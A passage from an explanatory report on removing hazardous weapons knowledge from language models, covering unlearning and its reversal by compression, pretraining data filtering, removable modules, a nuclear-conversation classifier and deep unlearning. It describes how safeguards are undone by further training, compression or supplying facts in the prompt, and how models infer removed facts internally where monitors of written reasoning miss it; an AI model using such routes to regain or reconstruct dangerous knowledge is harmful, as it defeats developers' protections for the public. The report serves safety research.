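| SimNPO | 25.0% | 25.0% | 29.5% |
| MANSU | 43.0% | 39.0% | 57.3% |

Gradient ascent trains a model to do worse on the text it should forget. NPO and SimNPO train it to avoid the answers it would have given. MANSU is the researchers' own method.

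The recovery in this table is much smaller than in the news tests. Gradient ascent on the whole model lowered the biology score by 50.3 points, and compression restored 5 of them, about a tenth. Sadhu and colleagues write that the gap is 6 to 7 points for every method of this type, but their table shows 5 and 2.7. They also treat a change of 1.6 points as too small to distinguish from measurement error, so some of the smaller differences may be measurement error too.

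The recovery was larger in another model, Qwen-3-8B, where SimNPO reduced the computer security score from 53.7 to 27 per cent and compression then restored 13.3 points, half of what the model had lost. A developer therefore can't assume that an unlearning method that survives compression in one model will survive it in another.

Most of the methods had a bigger problem than compression. Gradient ascent on the whole model and SimNPO removed almost all the hazardous biology, but they also reduced the model's general knowledge to about the level of guessing, which would make the model useless even if the forgetting lasted.

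The experiments didn't include RMU, so they don't show whether it would survive compression. RMU edits parameters in three layers, although the researchers describe it as disrupting activations without editing the model's parameters. Concentrating the changes in so few layers should make each one larger, which might help them survive. Survival isn't guaranteed, though, because gradient ascent on three layers of the Llama model also lost a little of its effect.

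### Making unlearning last

MANSU is designed to make changes that compression can't round away. It first identifies the parts of the model most responsible for its answers to the hazardous questions. It then changes only about 3 per cent of the parameters, avoiding those that matter most for other knowledge, and enlarges any change too small to survive rounding.

This partly worked. Compression lowered the Llama model's biology score further, from 43 to 39 per cent, but the compressed model kept 27 per cent of its original above-chance score. Qwen-3-8B kept 60 per cent after the same treatment.

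Sadhu and colleagues also measured whether unlearning had changed the connections that originally produced the hazardous answers. Each connection has a score for how much it contributes. They add up the changes in these scores and divide by the original total:

Divergence = sum of changes in scores / sum of original scores

If two connections have scores of 4 and 6, and unlearning reduces the first to 0 without changing the second, the divergence is 4 / 10, or 0.4. A result near 0 means the connections are intact, even if the model no longer gives the answers. On the biology questions, MANSU scored 1.14 and another method, LUNAR, scored 0.04. LUNAR redirects the model's activity by changing a different part of the model, so the original connections remained.

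A high divergence doesn't prove that the unlearning was precise. SimNPO scored even higher, at 1.43, because it damaged much of the model. The researchers therefore also measured how much activity changed outside the connections they had identified. That figure was 0.87 for SimNPO and 0.14 for MANSU.

The same study provides some evidence about chemistry, which Li and colleagues had decided not to unlearn. MANSU reduced the Llama model's WMDP chemistry score from 53.3 to 33.3 per cent, while its MMLU score fell by only about 2 points. But its score on chemistry questions it was meant to retain fell from 53.3 to 39.8 per cent, a loss of almost half its above-chance score. This supports Li and colleagues' worry about the side effects of unlearning chemistry, which once again barely showed in the average over all subjects.

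A developer that runs a model on its own servers can deal with the compression problem by testing the exact version customers will use. If the unlearned knowledge has returned, the developer can choose a different unlearning method or compress the model less. The developer can't do this once the model is available to download, because anyone can compress it to fit on a home computer and may unintentionally restore some of the hazardous knowledge.

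## Leaving hazardous knowledge out of the training data

Data filtering removes hazardous documents before training starts, so the model never learns from them and compressing it later can't restore knowledge from them. But the developer has to decide what to remove at the outset, and correcting a mistake may mean training the whole model again.

*Deep Ignorance*, presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2026, is one of the most detailed public tests of filtering. Researchers at the AI research group EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering. They targeted the intermediate tier, because they defined unwanted knowledge by the WMDP biology questions and the scientific papers that came with them.

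### How the filter works

The full version of the filter has four steps:

1. A language model reads 15,231 of the WMDP papers and picks out scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. After further checks, 6,178 terms remain on a blocklist.
2. A program searches every training document for these terms. It keeps any document that contains fewer than two of them.
3. A classifier, which is a small model trained to sort documents, reads the rest and estimates how likely each one is to contain proxy knowledge.
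4. The program removes documents that score above a chosen threshold, and the developer fills the gap with other text.

The blocklist is broad. It includes "coronaviruses", "bioinformatics" and "Newcastle disease virus", which infects poultry. A newsletter for chicken farmers that contained only the last of these terms would not go to the classifier, but it would if it also advertised a bioinformatics course, because it would then contain two listed terms.

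In one test, the blocklist caught 98 per cent of the documents that contained proxy knowledge (its recall), but only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged contained such knowledge (its precision). The share of flags that are false alarms could be higher in real training data, because proxy knowledge is much rarer on the web than in the test, where over a third of the documents contained it.

The classifier is meant to reduce these false alarms. Most of its training examples were scientific papers, so the researchers had a language model rewrite some of them as lectures, exams and articles to help the classifier recognise the same knowledge in other kinds of text. They also set a cautious threshold, removing a document if the classifier gave any part of it a probability above about 1 per cent of being hazardous.

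The models trained in two phases, and the two main filters differ only in the second:

| | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|
| First phase: 500 billion tokens of web pages | Blocklist alone; removes 8.42% of documents | The same |
| Second phase: 50 billion tokens, with more academic and instructional text | Blocklist alone; removes 9.36% of documents | Blocklist and classifier; removes 4.96% of documents |
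| What fills the gap in the second phase | Some repetition of the remaining text | Documents that the blocklist flagged but the classifier approved |

The 8.42 per cent of documents removed in the first phase amounts to about 35 million. The researchers also tried a much looser filter, which used the classifier in both phases and removed a document only if its score was above 50 per cent. It removed 0.94 per cent of documents in the first phase and 2.02 per cent in the second. The amount of text a developer loses therefore depends heavily on how many false alarms the developer will accept. Computation is a smaller concern, since even the most demanding version of the filter added less than 1 per cent to the computation needed for training.

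### What the filtered models knew

Some WMDP questions are easy to guess. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46 per cent of the biology questions right, and three language models all answered 405 of them correctly without seeing the question. The researchers removed those 405, which left 868. They also created a harder test, in which the model judges each possible answer separately, so it can't compare them.

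| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| WMDP biology, answers judged separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| LAMBADA (guessing the last word of a passage) | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |
| HellaSwag (choosing what happens next) | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% |

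On the multiple-choice questions, the strong filter removed 42 per cent of the above-chance score and the weak filter removed 50 per cent. That difference is within the margin of error for 868 questions. On the harder test, the strong filter brought the model's score down to chance, and the weak filter removed 84 per cent of the above-chance score.

The unlearning method RMU removed 82 to 89 per cent of the above-chance score on multiple-choice biology questions, but the WMDP experiments that measured this used different models from those in *Deep Ignorance* and included the easily guessed questions. *Deep Ignorance* compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text. Circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions and slightly worse on the harder test. Filtering is therefore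 not clearly better at lowering scores, and its main advantage is that the effect lasts longer.

The general scores barely changed, apart from a 7-point rise on LAMBADA with the weak filter. Removing virology papers is unlikely to make a model better at guessing the last word of a story, so the rise probably has some other cause. Small differences elsewhere in the table could be accidental too.

The researchers also tested the models on school and college biology questions and found only minor effects. They excluded virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlap with WMDP. But RMU damaged virology most, so the test omits the subject where one would most expect collateral loss.

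### How long the effect lasts

Durability matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and change. In its summary of *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI argues that suppressing knowledge after training is plausibly effective only when people have to use the model through a service the developer monitors.

To test durability, the researchers trained the filtered models further on biology papers of the kind they had removed. The models substantially resisted relearning this material for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, whereas earlier safeguards had typically failed within several hundred steps. Further training on unrelated Wikipedia text did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking.

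This is probably because methods applied after training leave much of the original knowledge in place, so a little more training can make it usable again. A filtered model has to learn the subject for the first time.

The researchers acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, since anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands more. They think obtaining suitable text would be harder, especially text about knowledge more dangerous than that in the WMDP papers. They may be right, but they did not test this, and they say the relationship between the effort of collecting such text and its effect on a model is poorly understood.

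Filtering also does little when someone supplies the missing information in the prompt. The researchers created 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and asked the models each question with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models did well when given the summary. A model with a search tool could therefore give answers that its training data did not contain.

The researchers point out that a person could use the same search tool without the model, so the model might provide little uplift. This argument is more convincing when the person already knows what to look for and can understand the papers.

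Adding circuit breaking stopped the filtered models from making good use of the summaries, although no combination of safeguards held up in every test. Circuit breaking would also frustrate a vaccine researcher who pasted in a paper and asked for help with it. Without it, filtered models can still use information they are given, so for models that stay on the developer's servers, the researchers suggest giving only approved users a database of the missing information.

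The researchers also tried teaching the models false information about biological threats, hoping this would interfere with learning the truth. It made little difference, and some of the false documents raised the models' scores. They suspect that text that resembled biology writing helped the models guess.

Filtering seems to work better for removing facts than for preventing bad behaviour. Other studies found that models trained on data filtered for toxic language were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour than models trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suggest that a precise scientific fact appears in few documents, so removing them can keep a model from learning it. Rudeness requires no specialised knowledge, and a model may need some examples of it to learn to avoid it.

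### Anthropic's filter for weapons information

Anthropic has tested a filter for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared models trained on filtered and unfiltered data, with the same number of documents in each set, in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They give the models' size only as "medium".

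Filtering lowered the score on WMDP questions from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. This removed a third of the above-chance score.

Scores on general knowledge, computer code and prose did not fall significantly. When the researchers made the filter more aggressive, it mainly hurt performance in ordinary chemistry and biology, the subjects closest to the material it was meant to remove.

The unfiltered model scored less than 9 points above chance, so it had little hazardous knowledge to lose. The results are encouraging about side effects, but avoiding them may be harder with a model that knows far more. The researchers measured success with WMDP questions, so their results, like those of *Deep Ignorance*, show an effect on the intermediate tier but don't directly show one on the most dangerous tier.

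The study also found that a classifier can do well in tests and still be a poor filter. The researchers compared several classifiers on documents written by a language model. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet instructed to look for weapons information, scored 0.96 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. It was too expensive to run on all the training data, so they used a much smaller classifier that scored 0.94.

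They then had the large model check the documents that the small one had flagged. This should have made the filter more accurate, but a model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the WMDP questions than one trained without any filter. Chen and colleagues suggest that the artificial test documents were too different from real training data. A developer therefore can't judge a filter by its classifier's test scores alone, and also needs to train models on the filtered data and test what they know.

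### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Every filter misses some documents. *Beyond Data Filtering*, from researchers in an Anthropic fellowship programme, tries to limit the damage by confining the unwanted subject to a small set of reserved parameters, which the researchers delete after training. They divide the training text into three groups:

- Text labelled as the unwanted subject can change only the reserved parameters.
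- For some of the text labelled as harmless, the researchers switch the reserved parameters off, so that the model learns to work without them.
- The remaining text, which may include unwanted documents that nobody has identified, can change any parameter.

The method works even for some documents without a label. In one experiment, the researchers tried to remove Spanish from a model with 64 million parameters, but left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. Afterwards the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1 per cent of the unlabelled text. An ordinary filter that missed the same documents would have let the model learn from all of them.

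This seems to happen because the reserved parameters become good at handling Spanish early in training, so unlabelled Spanish text that comes later mostly changes the same parameters.

The researchers also tried to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters that had trained on English Wikipedia. Biology made up 3.7 per cent of the text. They compared confinement with two filters:

| Method | What it targeted | Damage to medicine, chemistry and earth science | Biology text needed to relearn the subject |
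|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | Biology articles | Least | 85 million tokens |
| Strict filter | Biology, medicine, chemistry and earth science articles | Most | 92 million tokens |
| Confinement | Biology articles | In between | 92 million tokens |

Confinement also left the model worse at predicting biology text than either filter did. RMU was much less durable, since the model needed only 13 million tokens to relearn biology.

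The strict filter was more durable than the weak one because it also removed articles on medicine and chemistry, which often contain some biology. But this removed everything else in those articles too. Confinement let the model keep more of this neighbouring knowledge, but needed about 5 or 6 per cent more computing to reach the same general performance.

The models were too small to give meaningful results on tests such as WMDP, so the researchers measured how well each one predicted text.

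### One model with several switches

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) later extended the idea to several subjects at once by adding a small removable module to the model for each subject. Text about virology, for example, trains the virology module and has a limited effect on the rest of the model. A developer can then leave the module on for approved users and switch it off for everyone else.

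A developer could instead train one model on filtered data, then give a separate copy extra training for each group of approved users. This costs less than training each model from scratch, but the developer has to run several models, some of which may have few users. A single training run with modules for four subjects gives 16 possible combinations.

The researchers measured the results with a "compute ratio":

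Compute ratio = training the ordinary model needs to predict a subject equally well / all the training the ordinary model received

Suppose an ordinary model trains for 10,000 steps. If the modular model predicts virology text only as well as the ordinary model did after 2,000 steps, its ratio for virology is 0.2. Ideally, the ratio is close to 1 for subjects the developer wants to keep and close to 0 for those to be removed.

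Even perfect filtering leaves a model with whatever it can infer from the remaining text. In a test on children's stories, a model with 26 million parameters scored 0.99 on stories about alien encounters when the developer kept that topic. When the developer removed the topic of deadlines, the model scored 0.61 on stories about deadlines, compared with 0.65 for a model trained without them. Both scores are well above zero because stories about deadlines share most of their words and plots with other stories.

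The researchers then trained a model with 800 million parameters on web pages, code and scientific papers, with modules for virology, computer security, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Lisp stood in for specialised code that a company might want to restrict. Switching off a module removed knowledge of its subject about as effectively as filtering the training data, and the model still did nearly as well on general text as one trained on everything. In further tests on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the gap between having a subject and lacking it widened as the models grew.

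The modular models also resisted relearning about as well as filtered ones, but this test used only about half a million tokens. *Deep Ignorance* tested its models with about 600 times as much text, so the two sets of results don't show the same degree of durability.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a summary of the project, calls the results preliminary. The company has not used the method in any of its Claude models and is not sure it ever will. The experiments measured how well models predict text, not how well they carry out real tasks. Anthropic also warns that some dual-use abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

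It may also be possible to make a filtered model harder to retrain. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical text from the training data and also repeatedly trained the model to do worse on it. A model with 1 billion parameters then needed more than 20 times as many tokens to relearn medicine as a model that had only been filtered. Stronger suppression can make the model worse at other subjects, although this trade-off improved in larger models. The experiment covered medicine in general, which few developers would want to remove, so it does not show that the method can target a narrower subject.

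### How precise a filter can be

AI researchers disagree about whether filtering can remove hazardous knowledge without damaging a model's knowledge of related subjects. Sceptics doubt that a developer can separate the hazardous parts of dual-use science from the rest that precisely, especially in a large model that learns from many kinds of text. Supporters reply that replacing the removed documents with general biology text repairs most of the damage.

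The scores from *Deep Ignorance* give the reply some support. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points. The weak filter, which replaced some of the removed text with other scientific documents, lowered it by only 0.1 points. But the weak filter also removed fewer documents, so the replacements may not explain the smaller drop. To find out, researchers could train two models with the same filter, add replacement text for only one, and compare them on subjects such as virology and immunology.

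Replacement text also cannot make up for the loss of the hazardous knowledge itself. An extra article about cell division could help a model that has lost some general biology along with the virology papers, but the model still could not help a vaccine researcher who needs the virology.

More precise filters could still reduce accidental damage. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) studies filtering single tokens, since unwanted text often appears in otherwise harmless documents. Such a filter might remove one paragraph from the chicken farmers' newsletter and leave the advice on feed. However, it would have to judge much smaller pieces of text accurately, and labels for whole documents are already expensive.

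The dispute is hard to settle because AI companies publish little about their filters. *Deep Ignorance* reports that by 2025 several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the results. Some filtering also has other aims. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing personal data and adult content, and leaves tailored detection of individual harms for future training.

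Some sceptics object more broadly that even perfect filtering may not be enough, because a capable model could look up missing facts or work them out from general principles. If a developer can monitor the model well enough to prevent this, they argue, the same monitoring should also stop it from sharing hazardous knowledge it learned in training, so filtering adds little.

This argument is stronger for models on a developer's own servers than for open-weight models, which nobody can monitor once people have downloaded them. Even on a developer's servers, monitoring sometimes fails, and users could then extract less of the hazardous knowledge from a filtered model.

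How well a model can infer knowledge missing from its training data probably depends on the field. A model can find an unknown software flaw by studying the code, but many facts in biology come from experiments whose results are hard to predict, so a model that has never seen those results should find them harder to infer.

### Models trained on biological sequences

Filtering works differently for models that learn from biological sequences, such as ESM3 (proteins) and Evo 2 (mainly DNA). Both did worse on viral tasks because their developers left out viral data.

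Choosing what to exclude is easier with genetic sequences than with ordinary text, because databases usually record which organism a sequence came from. A developer can remove a group of viruses without judging what each document is about. But Evo 2's developers excluded all viruses that infect eukaryotes, which is broad enough that a scientist working on a viral disease of tomatoes loses the model's help along with anyone trying to make a human virus more dangerous.

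Viruses are also related by evolution, so data about one can reveal something about another. Wei, Siegel and Henderson report that training Evo 2 on related viruses can restore its ability to model human-infecting viruses. This weakens the case for relying on exclusion alone in open-weight biological models, particularly because many viral sequences are already public.

The recovered ability is still limited. Wei and colleagues describe Evo 2's predictions about viruses as too modest and unreliable to be easily turned into a weapon. Its predictions of how mutations affect a virus correlated with the real effects at only about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their virulence data covered only influenza A, so the model could do better or worse on other virus families.

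## Removing only the most dangerous tier

A developer could leave expert virology, chemistry and computer security in a model and remove only the knowledge that directly enables a mass-casualty weapon or attack. Researchers should lose much less than they would if the developer removed the intermediate tier. But the developer would have to describe the dangerous knowledge without spreading it, find it among a huge number of ordinary documents, and stop a capable model from working it out again.

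### The case for a narrow target

Hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to ask a chatbot for a weapon design. A vaccine researcher, for example, needs to know how a virus enters cells, but not how to attack a city with it. The few people who do need weapon designs, such as scientists at government weapons laboratories, have their own secure sources.

Removing the intermediate tier makes a model much less useful to that researcher. In the WMDP experiments, RMU removed most of each model's above-chance score on an ordinary virology exam. Removing only the most dangerous tier should leave most of this ordinary knowledge in place. It also doesn't depend on the proxy argument, because the developer removes the dangerous knowledge directly.

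In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) doubt that unlearning can control dangerous abilities in general, but part of their argument supports a narrow target. They consider privacy the most promising use of unlearning because the developer removes specific, identifiable data rather than trying to control a broad capability. Removing a short list of weapons documents is closer to that than removing a whole subject. They also warn that a model without detailed knowledge of software vulnerabilities may fail to recognise and avoid them. A narrow target would leave more of that knowledge in the model.

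A narrow rule is also easier to justify and to challenge. Suppose a filter removes a safety review of a gene therapy. If the rule covers only documents that directly enable a mass-casualty weapon, the review's author can object that the review does not do this. She would have little basis to object under a rule covering viral vector research, because the review is about a viral vector.

But she would first have to find out about the removal, and Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told Fortune (2025) that the big AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about such work.

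### Describing the target without revealing it

A filter needs a description of what to remove, and a precise list of the most dangerous facts would belong in the most dangerous tier. A good set of test questions would too, which is why Li and colleagues withheld their most sensitive ones. A classifier doesn't contain a readable list, but someone who stole it could use it to find the documents it was built to remove.

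Chen and colleagues faced this problem when they built Anthropic's filter for weapons information. One of the six methods they tried used a "canary model" trained on harmful documents. They classified a document as harmful if the canary model predicted its text much better than an ordinary model did. A company would have to guard such a model as carefully as the documents used to train it.

They also had no labelled examples of harmful documents. To make some, they put the WMDP questions to a version of Claude that doesn't refuse harmful requests. Their classifiers' test scores therefore measure how well the classifiers recognised intermediate-tier knowledge. A developer who wanted to target only the tier above would need different examples, and few companies have people who could safely write them.

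Written instructions may not be enough either. Chen and colleagues suggest that harm is too nuanced to specify in a simple prompt, and that a classifier may do better if it learns from labelled examples. If so, someone has to produce and store those examples.

The best reply is that governments already hold this knowledge and can help companies recognise it. In August 2025, Anthropic announced a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons, built with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes the classifier's purpose as distinguishing a scientist asking about reactors from a spy seeking weapons secrets.

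NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude in a secure environment, then wrote a list of signs that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. They kept the list at a classification level that let them share it with Anthropic, which turned it into a classifier.

Checking the classifier was difficult because the NNSA couldn't reveal its secrets and Anthropic couldn't hand over its users' conversations. Instead, they used artificial test prompts based on examples from the NNSA, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA confirmed which of the classifier's labels were right, and Anthropic refined the system and repeated the process.

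In Anthropic's preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms, and labelled 96.2 per cent of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that about 73 per cent of the prompts were harmful. A test of 300 prompts would therefore include only about 80 harmless ones. A classifier could label all 80 correctly and still have an underlying false-alarm rate of up to about 4 per cent.

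The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic tried it on a share of Claude's real conversations. It flagged some conversations in which people were only discussing events in the Middle East. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, classified these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running.

The project shows that a government can help a company recognise very sensitive requests without revealing the secrets behind them. It doesn't show that the same approach would work for training data, because the classifier screens conversations and removes nothing from the model. A conversation often indicates what a person wants, while a document may not. Nuclear weapons are also an unusually favourable case, because governments have spent decades deciding which nuclear facts to keep secret, whereas much of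 the sensitive research in biology appears in open journals.

A government could test a filtered model in a similar way. It would keep the questions secret, run the model on its own secure computers and tell the developer only the score. A developer whose model failed would then learn little about what to fix. More detailed feedback would help, but it would also reveal more. Even a score could reveal something. If a developer submitted two models that differed by one training document and only one passed, the developer would learn that the document was important.

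Secret tests would also bring back the problem that WMDP was meant to solve, because outside researchers couldn't check whether the questions covered enough routes to an attack. Secrecy also weakens the argument that a narrow rule is easy to challenge, since the scientist who wrote the gene therapy review can't dispute a definition she isn't allowed to read. A developer could publish the general rule, keep the details secret and let a panel of security-cleared scientists hear complaints. This would be slower than an open process, but the panel should have fewer disputes to settle under a narrow rule.

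### Finding a thousand documents in a billion

Suppose a developer has a billion training documents, of which 1,000 belong in the most dangerous tier. A filter catches 99 per cent of these and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others.

| | Most dangerous tier | All other documents |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 1,000 | 999,999,000 |
| Removed | 990 | 999,999 |
| Kept | 10 | 998,999,001 |

The filter is very accurate by ordinary standards, but only about one in a thousand documents it removes is a real target. Targets are so rare that even a tiny error rate on other documents produces far more wrong removals than correct ones.

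This undermines part of the case for a narrow target. Suppose the intermediate and most dangerous tiers together contain a million documents, and the developer uses an equally accurate filter for both. The filter removes 990,000 targets and 999,000 other documents, or about 2 million in all. The narrow filter removes about 1 million. Making the target a thousand times smaller only halves the loss, because the number of false alarms hardly changes. To get the full benefit of a narrow target, the developer also needs a much lower false-alarm rate.

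Showing that a filter has such a low false-alarm rate takes a large test. A developer who wanted to be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below 0.1 per cent would need to run the filter on about 3,000 harmless documents without a single false alarm. The test documents would also have to resemble real training data, including the borderline cases.

A million documents are only 0.1 per cent of the collection, and the filters in *Deep Ignorance* removed a far larger share with little effect on general scores. But false alarms are unlikely to be spread evenly across subjects. If the collection included 2 million documents on virology and half of the false alarms were among them, filtering would remove a quarter of them. An even spread would remove only 2,000.

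The developer could also check the flagged documents again with a second filter. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, the two together would remove about 980 targets and 1,000 innocent documents, and miss 20 targets. About half of the removed documents would then be targets, a much higher share than with one filter.

In practice, the two filters would probably make some of the same mistakes. For example, both might misclassify a manual on handling dangerous pathogens safely. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, a second check didn't improve the filter.

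People could do the second check instead. At two minutes each, a million documents would take one person about 33,000 hours, or roughly 17 years of full-time work. A large AI company could afford to hire enough reviewers, but it would have to trust all of them with the most dangerous material in its collection.

The developer could also make the filter less sensitive. If it caught 90 per cent of the targets and wrongly flagged 0.01 per cent of the other documents, it would remove 900 targets and about 100,000 other documents. The developer would keep 900,000 more of the other documents but miss 90 more targets.

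Whether that is a good trade depends on what the missed documents contain. A model may learn little from one copy of an obscure document. But if the filter consistently misses one dangerous item, the model may train on many versions of it and learn it well.

Developers can also make each false alarm less harmful by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. In experiments that used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* found that removing tokens reduced the unwanted ability just as much and did less damage to other abilities.

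Removable modules would also reduce the loss from wrongly flagged documents, because approved users could still use what the model learned from them. Everyone else would lose that knowledge, as they would with a filter.

### Working out what is missing

Suppose a family is planning a surprise party for a grandmother, and a cousin deletes every message that mentions it. The baker's diary still lists a cake with 80 candles for Saturday, the village hall is booked in the family's name, and the grandmother's brother has just bought a plane ticket. She could work out the secret from these facts, although none of them mentions a party.

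US Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, lets officials classify a collection of individually unclassified facts. Together, the facts must reveal a connection that meets the standard for classification and isn't apparent from the separate items. A filter that judges one document at a time can't apply this rule, because no single document contains the connection.

In the Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s, a US weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear weapon using only public information. In about three years, they produced a design that the laboratory considered credible. Keeping existing designs secret therefore did not stop trained people from developing one on paper, although it made them spend years on it. They did not have to build the weapon, which would have required materials and facilities that few countries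 had.

Barez and colleagues expect language models to have a similar ability. They distinguish knowledge, such as a specific fact, from capability, which comes from combining many pieces of knowledge. A model might reconstruct a forgotten dangerous chemical process from harmless chemistry, or a forgotten exploit from basic programming. Their paper is a review and reports no experiment of its own showing this. The argument is already persuasive for computer security, where Mythos Preview found flaws that nobody had described before. The evidence is more limited in biology, though further training on related viruses restored some of Evo 2's ability to model human-infecting ones.

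*Connecting the Dots* (2024) used harmless facts to test more directly whether a model could piece together censored knowledge from hints scattered across its training data. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model on the distances between an unnamed city and several known ones. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer other questions about it. In another, a model trained on the results of individual coin flips could determine whether the coin was biased.

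*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) tested a different kind of inference. The researchers taught GPT-4o facts about how several invented chatbots behaved, and the model could then identify which chatbot had written a set of sample responses. GPT-4o showed this ability for only some behaviours, and the smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of it. GPT-4o is well behind the best current models, so newer ones may be able to infer more.

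The models in *Connecting the Dots* made their inferences without writing out any reasoning. Developers can monitor written reasoning to some extent, as *Out-of-Context Abduction* points out, but inference inside the model is much harder to detect. They therefore can't count on noticing when a model reconstructs a dangerous fact.

These puzzles are still much easier than designing a weapon. The researchers supplied plenty of clues, all pointing to one answer. A longer reconstruction gives a model more chances to go wrong. If it has to infer five missing steps and gets each one right 90 per cent of the time, it will get all five right only 59 per cent of the time. So even if a model can sometimes guess a missing item, removing that item could make an attack slower and less reliable, especially in biology and chemistry, where checking a guess may take an experiment.

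### Removing the supporting facts

A developer could try to prevent reconstruction by also removing the facts that imply the dangerous one. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, call this deep unlearning. In their example, the fact to remove is that Camila Flores has a child called Wyatt Ross. Removing only that fact is not enough, because anyone can deduce it from the facts that her husband is Xavier Ross and that Xavier is Wyatt's father.

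To block the deduction, a developer has to remove the target and at least one of the supporting facts. Wu and colleagues look for a minimal set, which is a group of facts whose removal makes the deduction impossible, with no unnecessary facts in it. They then calculate two scores:

Recall = facts removed from the minimal set / all facts in the minimal set

Accuracy = other facts kept / all other facts

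Suppose a model knows 12 facts about a family, and the minimal set contains the target and one other fact. If an unlearning method removes the target and two facts outside the set, its recall is 1/2 and its accuracy is 8/10. When several minimal sets are possible, the researchers score the method against the one it came closest to removing.

Researchers tested four unlearning methods on four models with up to 8 billion parameters, using 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people. Although each test targeted only one fact, the methods either left too many of the supporting facts in place or removed more than 20 per cent of the unrelated facts. The methods worked better on larger models. Family relationships follow unusually neat rules, so the exact losses may not apply to scientific knowledge.

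Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, tested larger and newer models on facts from the Harry Potter novels. They compared removing only 100 target facts, removing the targets and every supporting fact that their search had found, and removing the targets and a "minimum cut". A minimum cut is the least costly group of supporting facts that breaks every known route to a target. For example, if three routes all rely on the same fact, removing that fact may be enough to break them all.

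Their main score measures how much unlearning weakens these routes. A route is only as strong as the supporting fact the model is least confident about. If the model's confidence in that fact falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the route scores 1 − 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.5. If the model gets any fact on the route wrong, the route scores 1. The table shows the results for one of the five unlearning methods they tested:

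| Model | What was removed | Average route score | Nearby facts answered as before | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets only | 0.56 | 95% | 81.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.95 | 61% | 82.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and minimum cut | 0.88 | 89% | 81.6% |
| Gemma4-31B-Base | Targets only | 0.39 | 93% | 76.2% |
| Gemma4-31B-Base | Targets and all supporting facts found | 1.00 | 20% | 74.8% |
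| Gemma4-31B-Base | Targets and minimum cut | 0.58 | 84% | 75.8% |

Removing only the targets left many routes usable. Removing all the supporting facts broke most or all of the routes but badly damaged nearby knowledge, especially in the Gemma model. The minimum cut avoided most of that damage, and it worked well in the Qwen model but less well in Gemma.

The "targets only" scores are above zero, so unlearning also weakened some facts nobody had targeted. A developer can't rely on this side effect, because when Wang and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters in the Qwen model, three of the five methods made the model more confident in the supporting facts.

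Another of their results supports keeping the list of targets short. With the minimum cut, the Qwen model's average route score was 0.99 for 50 targets but 0.73 for 200. The researchers suggest that their search may have found fewer of the routes to the extra targets. The scores also measure the model's remaining knowledge of the supporting facts, not whether it combines them.

For weapons knowledge, finding the routes would itself be hazardous. Wang and colleagues could check their search against a map of the relationships in the novels. An equivalent map for a weapon would show how to work out the dangerous knowledge from safer facts, so it would need as much protection as that knowledge. Without a map, a developer might miss many routes. On the Gemma model, the search found 1,376 valid routes, and searching the map found 2,794.

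A minimum cut would also remove some intermediate-tier knowledge, since many of the supporting facts would be in that tier. The loss could still be much smaller than from removing a whole subject. But some of the supporting facts might be essential to vaccine research, and the method as tested wouldn't protect them, because it bases the penalty for removing a fact on the model's confidence in it, not on its value to researchers. A developer could change the penalty to reflect that value.

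The developer might also have to repeat the process. Barez and colleagues expect developers to need several rounds to define what a model should unlearn, as they discover new ways for a harmful capability to appear. Each round of unlearning may add to the damage from earlier rounds.

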